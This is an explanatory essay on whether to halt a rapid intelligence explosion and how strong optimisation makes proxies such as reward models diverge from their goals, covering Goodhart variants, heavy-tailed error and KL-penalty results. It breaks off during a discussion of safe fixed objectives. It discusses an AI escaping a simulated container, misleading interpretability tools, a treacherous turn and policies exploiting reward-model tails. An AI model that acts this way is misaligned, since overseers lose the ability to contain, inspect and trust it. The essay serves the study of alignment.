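# Halting or bounding a rapid intelligence explosion, and why unlimited optimisation breaks alignment proxies

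## The argument and the terms it uses

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI so effectively that years of progress happen in months or less. FOOM is the informal name for the fastest version. The explosion would come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the next round of research. AI developers now discuss this as a practical matter. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that full recursive self-improvement might raise the risk of people losing control of AI systems.

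On 30 September 2022 the AI researcher Beren Millidge published a short blog post about what an explosion would mean for alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. He thought that aligning the end product looked exceptionally hard and that stopping the ascent looked much more tractable. His reasoning takes up only a few sentences in the original. Step by step, it runs as follows:

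1. Nobody has a reasonable bound on the optimisation power of a system after an explosion, meaning how strongly it can select for whatever it aims at.
2. A system that optimises strongly enough can go arbitrarily far off-distribution, into situations unlike those on which its designers trained and checked it.
3. Designers steer the system with a proxy, a measurable objective that stands in for what they want, and they have reason to trust the proxy only on-distribution.
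4. Methods of containing and overseeing the system rest on similar assumptions, because their designers had attempts of limited strength in mind.
5. After an explosion, then, people can rely on neither the proxy nor the containment.

Millidge puts the point about containment more bluntly: for all anyone knows, such a system could defeat any method of boxing it in.

### Proxies, distributions and bits

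The *Goodhart's Law* entry on the forum LessWrong retells a story about Soviet planning that illustrates the terms used here. Planners grade a factory on how many shoes it makes, so the factory makes large numbers of tiny, useless shoes. The planners' true goal was shoes that people could wear, and their proxy for it was the number of shoes. The proxy was sensible when they chose it because, across the ways factories then worked, a higher count usually meant that more people had shoes. Those ways of working, together with how often each occurred, are the distribution on which the proxy was reliable. A factory that makes only tiny shoes is outside that distribution, and its shoe count, though still accurate, no longer tracks what the planners wanted.

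AI developers face the same problem when they want a model's answers to be helpful, since a person has to read an answer carefully to judge how helpful it is. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes the usual workaround. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer, and use its predictions as the proxy.

Optimisation power has a unit. Suppose the factory manager can choose among 1,024 production plans and picks the one with the highest count. Only one plan in 1,024 does that well, and 1,024 is 2 multiplied by itself ten times, so the manager has exerted 10 bits of optimisation. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, gave the general rule: take the share p of possible outcomes that rank at least as high as the one achieved, and compute

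bits = log₂(1/p).

Each further bit halves the share. Twenty bits correspond to an outcome that about one random pick in a million would match.

This definition ranks outcomes by the optimiser's preferences. The manager's 10 bits measure selection for a high count, and the chosen plan could rank anywhere by wearability. The number of bits also depends on a baseline. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 follow-up on the same forum, makes this explicit by assuming a default distribution, which describes what would happen if the agent did nothing or took some standard action. Changing the default changes the number of bits for the same outcome.

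A commenter under Yudkowsky's post objected that the measure ignores how many attempts the optimiser needed and mostly reflects the size of the problem. The objection has some force, since a manager with 1,024 plans can never exceed 10 bits, however clever. "Unbounded" optimisation power therefore has to mean that the space of reachable outcomes is enormous and that nobody knows how small a part of it the system could hit. Yudkowsky also conceded that no one can calculate the exact figure for the vast majority of real problems. This is a problem for Millidge's alternative of holding a system to a fixed amount of optimisation power that is high but finite. Whoever enforced the limit would need a cruder unit that they could measure, such as the amount of computation.

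Bits of optimisation are closely linked to leaving the distribution. OpenAI measures the amount of optimisation by KL divergence, which is how far one probability distribution has moved from another. If an optimiser draws options at random until one falls in an acceptable set, the KL divergence equals the logarithm of one over the chance of landing in that set, which is the same formula as Yudkowsky's. So in this simple case stronger selection moves the distribution further by definition. But the selected options are still rare members of the original distribution, just as the best of 1,024 ordinary plans is still one of those plans. To reach a plan that no planner had ever seen, the manager has to search a wider space or invent new plans, and Millidge's second step relies on a powerful system doing that.

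### What a limit buys

Millidge compares the problem to one in mathematics, where very little is true of all functions but much more is true of those that satisfy some constraint. A function is any rule that assigns an output to each input. Knowing an arbitrary function's value at a thousand points tells you nothing about its value at the next one, however close, because the function could jump to any number there. One constraint Millidge names is that the function be Lipschitz, which prevents such jumps by limiting the change in output to at most a fixed amount L for each unit of distance between inputs.

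Applied to proxies, the constraint works like this. Call the gap between the proxy and the true goal the error. Let e₀ be the largest error at any situation the designers checked, and let d be the distance from a new situation to the nearest checked one. If the error changes by at most L per unit of distance, then

error at the new situation ≤ e₀ + L × d.

If something keeps the system within a distance D of the checked situations, the error cannot exceed e₀ + L × D, and designers can decide whether that much error is acceptable. Without a limit on distance, this bound can grow indefinitely, so the inequality no longer guarantees a maximum error.

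Engineers apply this reasoning to robots. In *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020) plan a robot's movements with a neural network that has imperfectly learned how the robot responds to commands. In their one-dimensional illustration, the network's error on its training points is at most 0.1161, every point in the region of interest lies within 0.3633 of a training point, and the error changes by at most L = 0.1919 per unit of distance. The error in that region is therefore guaranteed to be at most 0.1161 + 0.1919 × 0.3633, or about 0.186. At a distance of 100, the same formula would allow an error of about 19, even assuming that L stays the same, and Knuth and colleagues point out that L can be larger outside the region where they estimated it.

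Their planner therefore stays within the region where the network is reliable. They tested it with learned models of a quadrotor drone and a robot arm, and compared it with a planner that used the same networks but ignored the error bound. The unrestricted planner could fail to keep the machine on its planned path and become unsafe. This is a small, physical example of both Millidge's worry and his remedy. Because the networks were the same, the safety came from limiting where the planner could go.

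More recent work shows the dependence on assumptions even more clearly. In *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks*, Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh (2025) ask how wrong a network could be at a new point, given every function that fits its training data. They call the general problem intractable, but a bound follows almost immediately once they assume that the true function and the network both have a known Lipschitz constant L. The error is then at most 2L times the distance to the nearest training point, plus the largest measurement error in the data. (The factor of 2 arises because the two functions may change in opposite directions.) Using this bound requires knowing L, which engineers can estimate for a drone by sampling pairs of points. Nobody has a comparable constant for the gap between a reward model and what people want, or an agreed way to measure distance between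 the situations in which an AI system might act.

The comparison therefore supports only the conclusion that proxies are no longer guaranteed to hold up off-distribution, which is narrower than Millidge's phrasing that going off-distribution "destroys" them. The error may grow without limit, but it need not, and some proxies might hold up well even far off-distribution. Losing the guarantee might be tolerable for a system that people could switch off and repair after a mistake, but much less so for one that could also escape its container.

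Millidge makes a parallel argument about containment. If designers could cap a system's optimisation power, they could also cap how much of it goes into breaking out of a "simbox", a simulated environment built to hold and test an AI system, or into misleading the interpretability tools researchers use to inspect a model's internals. The parallel is loose, because a proxy fails gradually while a container holds until the system finds a hole. A container with no holes would hold against any amount of searching, so the argument must also assume that real containers always have some, which most security engineers would probably accept.

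### Why stopping might be easier than aligning

If the argument is right about what happens after an intelligence explosion, Millidge thinks the better course is to prevent one, mainly because there are more ways to succeed. Very few of the objectives a designer could write down may stay safe under any amount of optimisation, whereas many different arrangements would keep an explosion from starting. Prevention also requires only breaking the tight loop in which a system modifies itself, while alignment has to be built. People can start this work on existing systems, without understanding the insides of a machine that does not yet exist.

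Millidge proposes penalising a system during training for modifying itself, changing its own hardware or gathering resources. He accepts that these penalties are also proxies, but argues that they would hold because a system that never undergoes an intelligence explosion never gets far enough from its training distribution to break them. This is consistent but leaves little margin, because the penalties must themselves keep the system within the range where they work.

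Two other difficulties seem more serious. First, a target that is large for one system may be small for the world, because every developer able to start an explosion would have to keep refraining. Millidge expects coordination to be fairly easy because almost nobody stands to gain, on average, from an explosion without a solution to alignment. That holds only if developers agree about the danger and give up little by refraining. Second, Millidge pictures a system rewriting itself. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses "recursive self-improvement" both for this and for AI systems building an entirely new system, with people still doing some or most of the work. A company could run this second kind of loop even if its models were perfectly averse to modifying themselves.

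### The condition on returns, and where the idea comes from

Millidge noted that all of this matters only if an explosion can happen, which requires each improvement to make the next one easier by enough to keep the process going. The returns to adding computation or parameters diminish steeply, he wrote, so more hardware alone would not produce FOOM unless those trends broke. He was unsure how large the returns are on effort spent on self-improvement itself. If they are low, researchers can work on alignment by trial and error, using systems that range from below human ability to slightly above it. If they are high, researchers must either prevent the explosion or get alignment right the first time.

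In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every human intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Ord makes explicit that the step repeats, with one system building a second, which builds a third. Good wanted this to happen soon, and he opened the paper by claiming that the survival of man depended on building such a machine early. The worry that occupies Millidge appears only in a proviso, where Good wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

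Returns became the main point of dispute in late 2008, when Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated in a series of blog posts, later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky observed that, until now, whatever did the improving stayed roughly the same while its products got better. Evolution shaped brains without brains reshaping evolution, and human brains built up science without redesigning themselves. He compared this to a bond whose owner spends the interest, so the total paid out grows linearly, and an AI that rewrites its own methods to an owner who buys more bonds with the interest, so the total grows exponentially. With a chain of such feedbacks, he thought, the process should either peter out quickly or go FOOM, because steady growth in between would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

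Hanson answered with the precedent of Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who proposed in 1962 using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. This was about as good a start on a self-improving loop as anyone could want, but the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never became radically productive. Hanson thought the team fell short because good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. For a real explosion, he wrote, the feedback must be "much stronger than contrary muting effects", and he did not think Yudkowsky had shown that it would be. Yudkowsky had pointed to obvious flaws in human thinking, but those flaws don't show how hard it is to build something better.

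Yudkowsky said that his argument did not need an intelligence explosion to happen in a week, and that one lasting two years would do. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year in which to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought a project could, with difficulty, stay secret for two years. He hoped instead that someone would have enough insight to build an AI whose values would survive a billion rounds of self-modification. Fourteen years later, Millidge accepted much of Yudkowsky's account of the danger but gave up on that remedy.

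Much of his argument can be tested. How quickly does a proxy diverge from its goal as optimisation increases, and do some proxies never diverge? How much information must an objective contain to stay safe under unlimited optimisation? Have containment and monitoring failed against systems more capable than their designers expected? Does AI labour produce enough research progress to sustain the feedback loop, or would chip shortages and slow experiments slow it first? If a limit is worth having, can anyone enforce it on competing developers for long enough to matter?

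## How stronger optimisation separates a proxy from its goal

How quickly a proxy parts from its goal depends on the error between them. Researchers usually study this with a one-line model:

M = G + ξ.

G is the true value of an option, M is its score on the proxy, and ξ (xi) is the error, the difference between them. Optimising means picking options with high M, and a stronger optimiser picks from a smaller fraction at the top. Suppose an employer hires whoever did best in an exam. The mark, M, depends partly on ability, G, and partly on luck, coaching and generous marking, which make up ξ. The best of twenty candidates probably has more ability and a higher ξ than the average candidate. The best of twenty thousand will have an exceptional mark, but the employer can't tell from the mark alone how much of it is ability.

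### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms by which selecting for M can stop producing G. It builds on Garrabrant's earlier forum post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, which illustrates all four with basketball, using height as the proxy for ability.

Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-foot man in his twenties would probably lose to the best six-foot-three player. Anyone who selects for height also selects for the difference between height and ability. This is regressional Goodhart, and it affects every imperfect proxy. Garrabrant considers it by far the most benign of the four kinds of Goodhart effect, because the option with the highest proxy score is still the best bet, though it tends to turn out worse than its score suggested.

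In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Among ordinary people, height and basketball ability go together. But Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres, would have struggled to play. His height came from a pituitary disorder, and he needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his legs and feet. Sometimes the proxy was only a simplification that fitted the observed range. In other cases something changes beyond that range, as when the wind exceeds a gauge's design limits and the readings come out too low. Millidge's argument about leaving the distribution relies mainly on this mechanism. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that the problem may appear only under strong optimisation, with no sign of it under weak optimisation.

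Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal. For example, a person who wants to be taller might notice that good basketball players are tall and take up basketball, but practice does not cause height. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a version for language models. If informative answers tend to be longer, a reward model may learn to reward length, and selecting for high scores then yields longer answers that are no better.

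In adversarial Goodhart, another agent games the proxy to serve its own goals, as when aspiring professionals lie about their height. In a well-known but possibly untrue story, the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Garrabrant also includes the "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves as people want only while it lacks the power to do otherwise, so good behaviour in training stops predicting what it will do later.

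These mechanisms need very different amounts of optimisation. Regressional failure requires only choosing among options with noisy scores. Causal failure requires an intervention, but it can be as simple as carrying an umbrella to try to make it rain. Extremal failure requires reaching unusual options, which a clever optimiser can do by design and a crude one by trying an enormous number of things. Only adversarial failure needs a capable agent, one that can work out how the proxy operates. *Embedded Agency* ranks the four in roughly this order and warns that solving some of them does not solve Goodhart's law as a whole. The 2022 work on reward models, for example, treated adversarial effects as unlikely because its models were too weak, and warned that its results might break down for sufficiently strong models.

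In this model, regressional failure occurs when ξ is plain noise. In the extremal case ξ behaves differently at high M, in the causal case the optimiser raises only ξ, and in the adversarial case someone else chooses ξ. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that "adversarial" is too broad a category to be very useful, and that Goodhart's original remark does not seem to be about regressional effects at all. The historical point may be right, but plain noise can do more damage than is usually assumed.

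### How much of a high score is real

Suppose G and ξ are independent and each follows the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. We draw 1,000 options and pick the one with the highest M. The variances add, so M follows a bell curve with variance 2 and standard deviation √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve lies on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 3.24 × 1.41 ≈ 4.6. G and ξ contribute equally to the spread, so on average each accounts for half of the winner's score. The winner is therefore worth about 2.3, compared with 0 for an average option.

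Selecting the best of 1,000 options on G itself would have produced a G of 3.24. Because of the noise, matching that figure by selecting on the proxy takes roughly a quarter of a million options. But G keeps rising as the number of options grows. The best of a million scores about 6.9 on the proxy, of which 3.4 is G.

The next example changes only the error, which now has a heavy tail. This means that extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. Formally, the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Here the error follows Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to variance 1. M and G still have a correlation of 0.71, so the proxy looks as good as before by the usual check. But about one option in 600 now has an error above 5, compared with one in 3.5 million under the bell curve.

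| Options compared | KL divergence (nats) | True value of the winner, normal error | True value of the winner, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 3.4 | 0.06 |

With the heavy-tailed error, the true value of the winning option peaks at a few dozen options and then falls as the search widens. Its score keeps rising, from about 7 for the typical winner among 1,000 options to about 67 among a million, and nearly all of that 67 is error.

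When the error follows a bell curve, enormous errors are so rare that a high score usually means the true value and the error are both fairly high, and an option scoring m has an expected true value of m/2. With this heavy-tailed error, a high score is more likely to come from an enormous error alone. The expected true value at a high score m is then about 4/m, or about 0.04 for an option that scores 100. Garrabrant's claim that the option with the highest score is still the best bet therefore holds only for some kinds of noise.

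For the best of n options, the KL divergence from the original distribution is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits). For n = 1,000 this gives 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91. Choosing only from the top thousandth of the distribution would give the full 6.91. The best of 1,000 random draws moves a little less, because it sometimes falls outside the top thousandth. For language models, *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the formula is an upper bound and can overstate the distance. If a model nearly always gives the same answer, picking the best of 1,000 samples hardly changes anything.

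In the worked example, the KL divergence depends only on n, so someone who monitored only that divergence could not distinguish the search that triples the gain from the one that eliminates it.

### What decides whether Goodhart's law applies

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) examines several combinations of goal and error. For each, it analyses how the correlation between the proxy M and the goal G among the top share α of options changes as α shrinks.

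When the goal G and the error are both normally distributed, the correlation between proxy and goal falls to zero as selection gets stronger, but extremely slowly. The proxy stays useful as long as α, the fraction of options selected, is larger than roughly exp(−1/(2ε²)), where ε is the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the goal. When ε is 0.1, the proxy stays useful until selection reaches about one option in 5 × 10²¹. If G lies between 0 and 1 and the error follows an exponential distribution, G rises and then levels off, after which further selection neither helps nor harms.

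The outcome is worse when G lies between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law, in which the chance of exceeding x shrinks only as a fixed power of x. As selection strengthens, the average G of the selected options rises, then drops sharply, and ends up where it would have been without selection. During the drop, M and G are negatively correlated among the top options. An option with a low G needs a larger error to reach the selection threshold. With power-law errors, the typical overshoot grows with the error required, so the very highest scores tend to belong to options with low G.

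The opposite happens when the goal and the error both follow power laws and the goal has the heavier tail. The correlation between proxy and goal among the top options then approaches 1, so the proxy improves as selection gets stronger. For example, an investor looking for a company that might grow ten-thousandfold can tolerate modest errors in the accounts. Unlimited optimisation therefore does not ruin every proxy. For independent errors, the outcome depends mostly on whether the extreme scores come from the goal or from the error.

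Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, sort the possibilities by what happens to the expected value of G.

| Goodhart's law is | Expected true value as selection on M grows without limit | A case that produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Rises to its maximum, and M stays informative | Heavy-tailed goal, light-tailed error |
| Benign | Rises to its maximum, though the correlation with M fades | Normal goal and normal error |
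| Weak | Stays below its maximum | Light-tailed goal, independent heavy-tailed error |
| Strong | Falls to its minimum | Light-tailed goal, heavy-tailed error that is larger for worse options |

The two papers use "strong" differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang apply it whenever M and G become negatively correlated among the top options. By the later paper's definition, the heavy-tailed example with a million options is only weak, because its true value returns to the average but never goes below it.

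If the error is independent of the goal, selecting on the proxy cannot make the average outcome worse than picking at random, because a better option is always at least as likely to clear any threshold as a worse one. Selection can do worse than random only if the error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct such a case, in which the error averages zero and has the same variance for every value of the goal G, but has a thicker tail for worse options. Selecting for the proxy M then drives the expected value of G to minus infinity.

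Dependence between the goal and the error isn't always harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that when both are normally distributed, the outcome stays benign whatever their correlation, as long as the goal varies more than the error. In their heavy-tailed case, surprisingly, the expected value of G sinks towards its minimum faster when the error has a lighter tail, because of the way they tie the error to the goal. So when goal and error depend on each other, the weight of the tail doesn't determine the outcome by itself.

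Such dependence can arise naturally. In a small simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, an algorithm recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the user has already consumed. The developers' measure underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.8, which most people would consider good. The best version has a true value of 56,539, but the version with the highest measured score, 61,099, has a true value of only 986. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not present this as compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows that picking the highest-scoring version can give a very bad result even when the measure correlates well with the goal.

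Nobody knows which case describes an advanced AI system. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that developers should treat the strong case as a plausible default. Their reason is that people cannot write down what they want from a general-purpose system, so they cannot measure the tail of the error or locate the breaking point in advance, and the error can grow along any dimension the proxy leaves out. They acknowledge that the theorems cover only particular families of distributions. Their argument seems a convincing reason not to assume the benign case, but it is a weaker reason to expect the strong one, because if the tail cannot be measured, developers also do not know that it is heavy.

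### Small distances and heavy tails

Developers who train a language model on the scores of a reward model commonly add a penalty for KL divergence from the base policy, the model's behaviour before this training. The penalty is meant to keep the model where the reward model is accurate. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this can fail when the proxy's scores are heavy-tailed. For any gain in average score and any limit on divergence, however small, some policy achieves that gain within that limit. It behaves like the base policy almost all the time and very occasionally produces something with an extremely high score.

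With the heavy-tailed error from the worked example, a policy can raise its average proxy score while barely departing from the base policy. Under the base policy, scores above a million occur about twice in 10¹⁹ answers. If a new policy produces them once in 100,000 answers and changes nothing else, its average score rises by at least 10. Its KL divergence from the base policy is only about 0.0003 nats, compared with 5.9 for taking the best of 1,000 answers. The other 99,999 answers are as good as before. Kwa and colleagues call the result catastrophic Goodhart, meaning that the proxy score grows without limit while the true value ends up no higher than the base policy's.

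When the errors are light-tailed, the conclusion reverses, and a limited divergence allows only a limited gain in score. If the true value is also light-tailed, and is unbounded and independent of the error, relaxing the penalty raises the true value without limit.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, to find out which case applies in practice. The smaller model's scores on random text looked roughly normal, as did the larger model's scores on 16,000 texts from a chat model. The larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. They also searched for inputs with extreme scores and found none worth exploiting. A policy that used the best of them 1% of the time would have moved more than 13 nats but gained less than 0.03 in average reward.

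This is fairly good news about those two models, but light-tailed scores only suggest light-tailed errors, and Kwa and colleagues think the errors are probably not independent of quality. Future sources of reward may also have heavier tails. But the catastrophic policies are only one of many families that score well, and training might never find them.

### Whether a capable system has to search

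All of this describes a process that compares options by M and keeps the top ones. In December 2022 Millidge asked, in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, whether a capable AI would work like that. He distinguished two kinds of optimiser:

- A direct optimiser takes a situation x and searches for the answer y with the highest score.
- An amortised optimiser first fits a function f to a large set of solved examples, and from then on simply answers f(x).

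A chess program that explores the tree of possible moves is a direct optimiser. It needs only the rules, and with more computing time it can search deeper. An amortised chess player would have to learn from millions of games before it could choose moves without searching. (The term comes from spreading the heavy computation of training over many uses that each need little.) Most machine learning is amortised, but many strong systems combine the two methods. The Go program AlphaGo, for example, uses learned judgement to guide a search. Millidge thought that people are also hybrids, and that advanced AI would probably be a hybrid that relies mainly on amortised optimisation.

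The difference grows with computing power. With an unlimited amount, a direct optimiser finds the highest-scoring option, however strange, and this is where heavy tails and extremal failures cause harm. An amortised optimiser only gets better at reproducing the solutions in its data. Millidge gives the example of asking a language model for a textbook from the year 2100 that explains how alignment was solved. The training data contain no such book, so a better model produces a better imitation of how people today imagine it. He concluded that if unsafe behaviour has little weight in the data, more computation should make an amortised system safer, and the main danger is that it generalises wrongly. His argument from three months earlier, in which a system optimises its way arbitrarily far off-distribution, therefore fits a direct optimiser much better than an amortised one.

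Readers of the post pointed out several ways search could reappear. A network might learn to search internally if that is the best way to reproduce good solutions. Millidge had raised this possibility, but thought it would be difficult for a network that passes each input through a fixed number of steps. One commenter replied that nobody really knows what architecture a direct optimiser needs. Another warned that a system can behave as if it had a goal without searching internally.

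Search can also happen outside a single pass through the model. A language model reads its own output as it generates, so it can write a plan and then follow it. One commenter noticed that GPT-4 wrote better code that way. Millidge's footnote describes "chain of thought" prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning, as a very basic form of direct optimisation. People can also build a planner around a model, as in AutoGPT, a program that runs a language model in a loop.

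Another objection is that an amortised system can learn to reproduce unwanted solutions in its training data. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards for its own attempts, more computing power means more attempts, which may include the unwanted solutions that a direct optimiser would have found. Removing them from the data could be as hard as removing them from a direct optimiser's search.

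Later developments most strongly support the objections about written reasoning and added planners. Developers trained models such as OpenAI's o1 to reason at length before answering, apparently by rewarding correct answers to problems with known solutions. That kind of training adds search when the model is used. It also selects for M during training, so the amortised part of the system is optimised for the proxy too. Millidge's distinction is still useful for asking where in a system selection happens and how strong it is, but it no longer gives much reason to expect that capable systems will do without search.

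### Do abilities generalise further than good behaviour?

If the main danger in an amortised system is that it generalises wrongly, it matters which of its properties generalise best. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky, expects a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system's capabilities suddenly begin to generalise to many new fields while its alignment generalises much less well.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, reviewed the dispute in 2025 in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* and quoted Yudkowsky's reason for agreeing with Soares, which is that false beliefs lead to failed predictions, and training corrects whatever caused the failures. But a goal that matches the designers' wishes in every test and departs from them elsewhere produces no failure for training to correct. In the model's terms, experience keeps reducing a system's errors about the world, but nothing comparable reduces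 ξ outside the tested situations.

Soares and Yudkowsky use human evolution as their main example. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, and it gave them hunger and sexual desire, which served that end in the ancestral environment. Their abilities later extended far beyond the conditions in which they evolved, and people reached the Moon without any selection for rocket engineering. But their drives did not turn into a wish for as many descendants as possible, and people also invented contraception.

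*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) argues that human evolution is a bad analogy for AI training. Animals learn throughout their lives, but almost everything they learn is lost when they die, and selection only slightly changes the mix of traits in the next generation. Human capabilities jumped when culture allowed learning to accumulate across generations. AI training discards nothing comparable. *A lens on the sharp left turn* summarises the point by comparing training to one continuous lifetime, with no large store of wasted learning to recover. Pope's argument weakens the case for a sudden jump in capabilities, but it doesn't show that an AI's goals will stay aligned if its capabilities reach the same level gradually.

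Byrnes cites Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace, who dispute how badly the human case turned out, pointing out that humans have not died out and that most still want children. Whether that counts as success depends on what purpose one attributes to evolution, and Byrnes reasonably concludes that the question has no answer.

Millidge argued in 2024 that alignment probably generalises further than capabilities, because people find it much easier to judge an outcome than to bring it about. Someone with no idea how to make a super-plague can still firmly oppose making one. An AI system that learns preferences from people can therefore learn preferences about things that neither it nor anyone else can yet do, and it can ask when it is unsure. This is in slight tension with his 2022 warning that proxies fail off-distribution. The two views are compatible if the 2024 argument concerns systems that stay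 in contact with people and the 2022 warning concerns a system that has advanced far beyond them.

Byrnes locates the disagreement in much the same place. Science advances when people generate ideas, select the good ones and build on them. An AI system that did this by itself would keep changing its situation, because new knowledge brings new options. He illustrates the problem with an imaginary designer called Ev, who gives early humans sensible drives, tests them in Africa 100,000 years ago and returns today. She finds ice cream, video games and drugs that suppress the hunger she installed. The drives haven't changed, but she chose them when humans had different options.

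The optimists assume that the system robustly wants to be helpful, and that people can give their opinion on each new option as it comes up. The pessimists doubt that this motivation would survive so many changes of circumstance, particularly if the system works through them unsupervised. In January 2025, almost two years ago, Byrnes judged that publicly available models did not yet combine the three ingredients to any significant degree. He was mostly pessimistic about what would happen once they did.

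People read evolutionary history in opposite ways, so this single example cannot settle the disagreement. But if Byrnes is right about its source, the pace of change matters as much as its extent. The same proxy might keep working if people can check and correct it after every step, but fail if a system takes a hundred steps between checks. So even someone who doubts that strong optimisation ruins most proxies has a reason to slow a rapid intelligence explosion.

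## How much information a safe fixed objective would need

A proxy that recorded people's verdict on every possible outcome would survive any amount of optimisation, but nobody could write one. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves, under certain assumptions, a minimum amount of information that a designer would have to put into a proxy for it to be safe. The paper is the closest formal counterpart to Millidge's argument.

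### A designer, an agent and two baselines

In Marklund and colleagues' model, a designer has a true reward function, r*, that scores every outcome between −1 and 1. This function is too complicated to write down, so the designer gives the agent a proxy, r̂. The agent knows exactly how its environment works and picks the policy, or rule of behaviour, with the highest expected proxy score. The proxy could be a hand-written formula or a reward model trained on people's choices. It must score outcomes alone, whatever actions led to them, and the designer must fix it before the agent learns about the environment. The researchers call such objectives consequentialist.

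They define catastrophe by comparing the agent with two baselines. One is the do-nothing baseline, which is the best average result from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, a humanoid robot run by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless.

The arbitrary-objective baseline is what happens when a fully informed agent competently pursues a goal unrelated to r*. If the same robot were superintelligent and an untrained network scored what its cameras saw, the robot would rearrange the world to produce whatever images happened to score well. Marklund and colleagues expect the average true reward to be near zero, far below that of the robot on the floor.

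A catastrophe is an average true reward below a threshold between these baselines. The theorems assume that the do-nothing baseline is the higher of the two, which the robot example makes plausible but doesn't prove. If the designer sets the threshold just under the do-nothing baseline, even a slightly harmful agent counts as catastrophic.

### The minimum number of bits

Theorem 1 applies when the rewards of different outcomes are independent of one another, and of which outcomes the agent can bring about. To stay above the threshold, the proxy must then satisfy

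bits about r* in the proxy ≥ KL factor ÷ attainability.

The KL factor is the KL divergence between two biased coins. One lands heads with probability V, the threshold. The other does so with probability b, the arbitrary-objective baseline plus half its standard deviation:

KL factor = V log₂(V/b) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − b)).

An outcome's attainability is the highest probability with which an agent that knows the environment could produce it, averaged over the environments the agent might face. The theorem uses the attainability of the most attainable outcome.

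Marklund and colleagues explain the result with a toy case in which 1% of outcomes are safe and the agent will be able to reach only one in every billion outcomes. Imagine the outcomes as buttons scattered at random over a billion rooms. One random room unlocks, and the agent presses the button in it that the proxy ranks highest. The designer must write the proxy without knowing which room will open.

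To raise the chance of a safe press in one room from 1% to 50%, the proxy must contain at least 2.33 bits of information about that room's buttons. Rewards are independent, so information about one room doesn't help in another. Concentrating on some rooms and neglecting others doesn't lower the total. For a billion rooms, the proxy therefore needs at least 2.33 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes.

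The table shows how this minimum changes, with the threshold fixed at 0.5.

| Attainability of the most attainable outcome | Minimum if b = 0.01 | Minimum if b = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 bits | 9.0 bits |
| 1 in 1,000 | 291 bytes | 1.1 kilobytes |
| 1 in a billion | 291 megabytes | 1.1 gigabytes |
| 1 in a trillion | 291 gigabytes | 1.1 terabytes |

The information requirement depends far more on how hard outcomes are to attain than on b. Making b ten thousand times smaller roughly quadruples the requirement, while making outcomes a thousand times harder to attain multiplies it by a thousand.

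Whether 290 megabytes is a lot depends on where the information comes from. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) puts the data for training on human preferences at tens of millions of tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with trillions for pretraining, the initial training on text. At about four bytes per token, a trillion tokens is 4 terabytes, so 290 megabytes is less than 0.01 per cent of that. But when a person picks the better of two answers, the choice conveys at most one bit about what they want. Collecting 290 megabytes, or about 2.33 billion bits, that way would take 74 years at one choice per second without a break.

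### Why the real figure might be far larger

Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. In the do-nothing baseline, people run the grid as they do today. An agent acting at random would pose little threat to the grid, because even getting a code change accepted takes competence.

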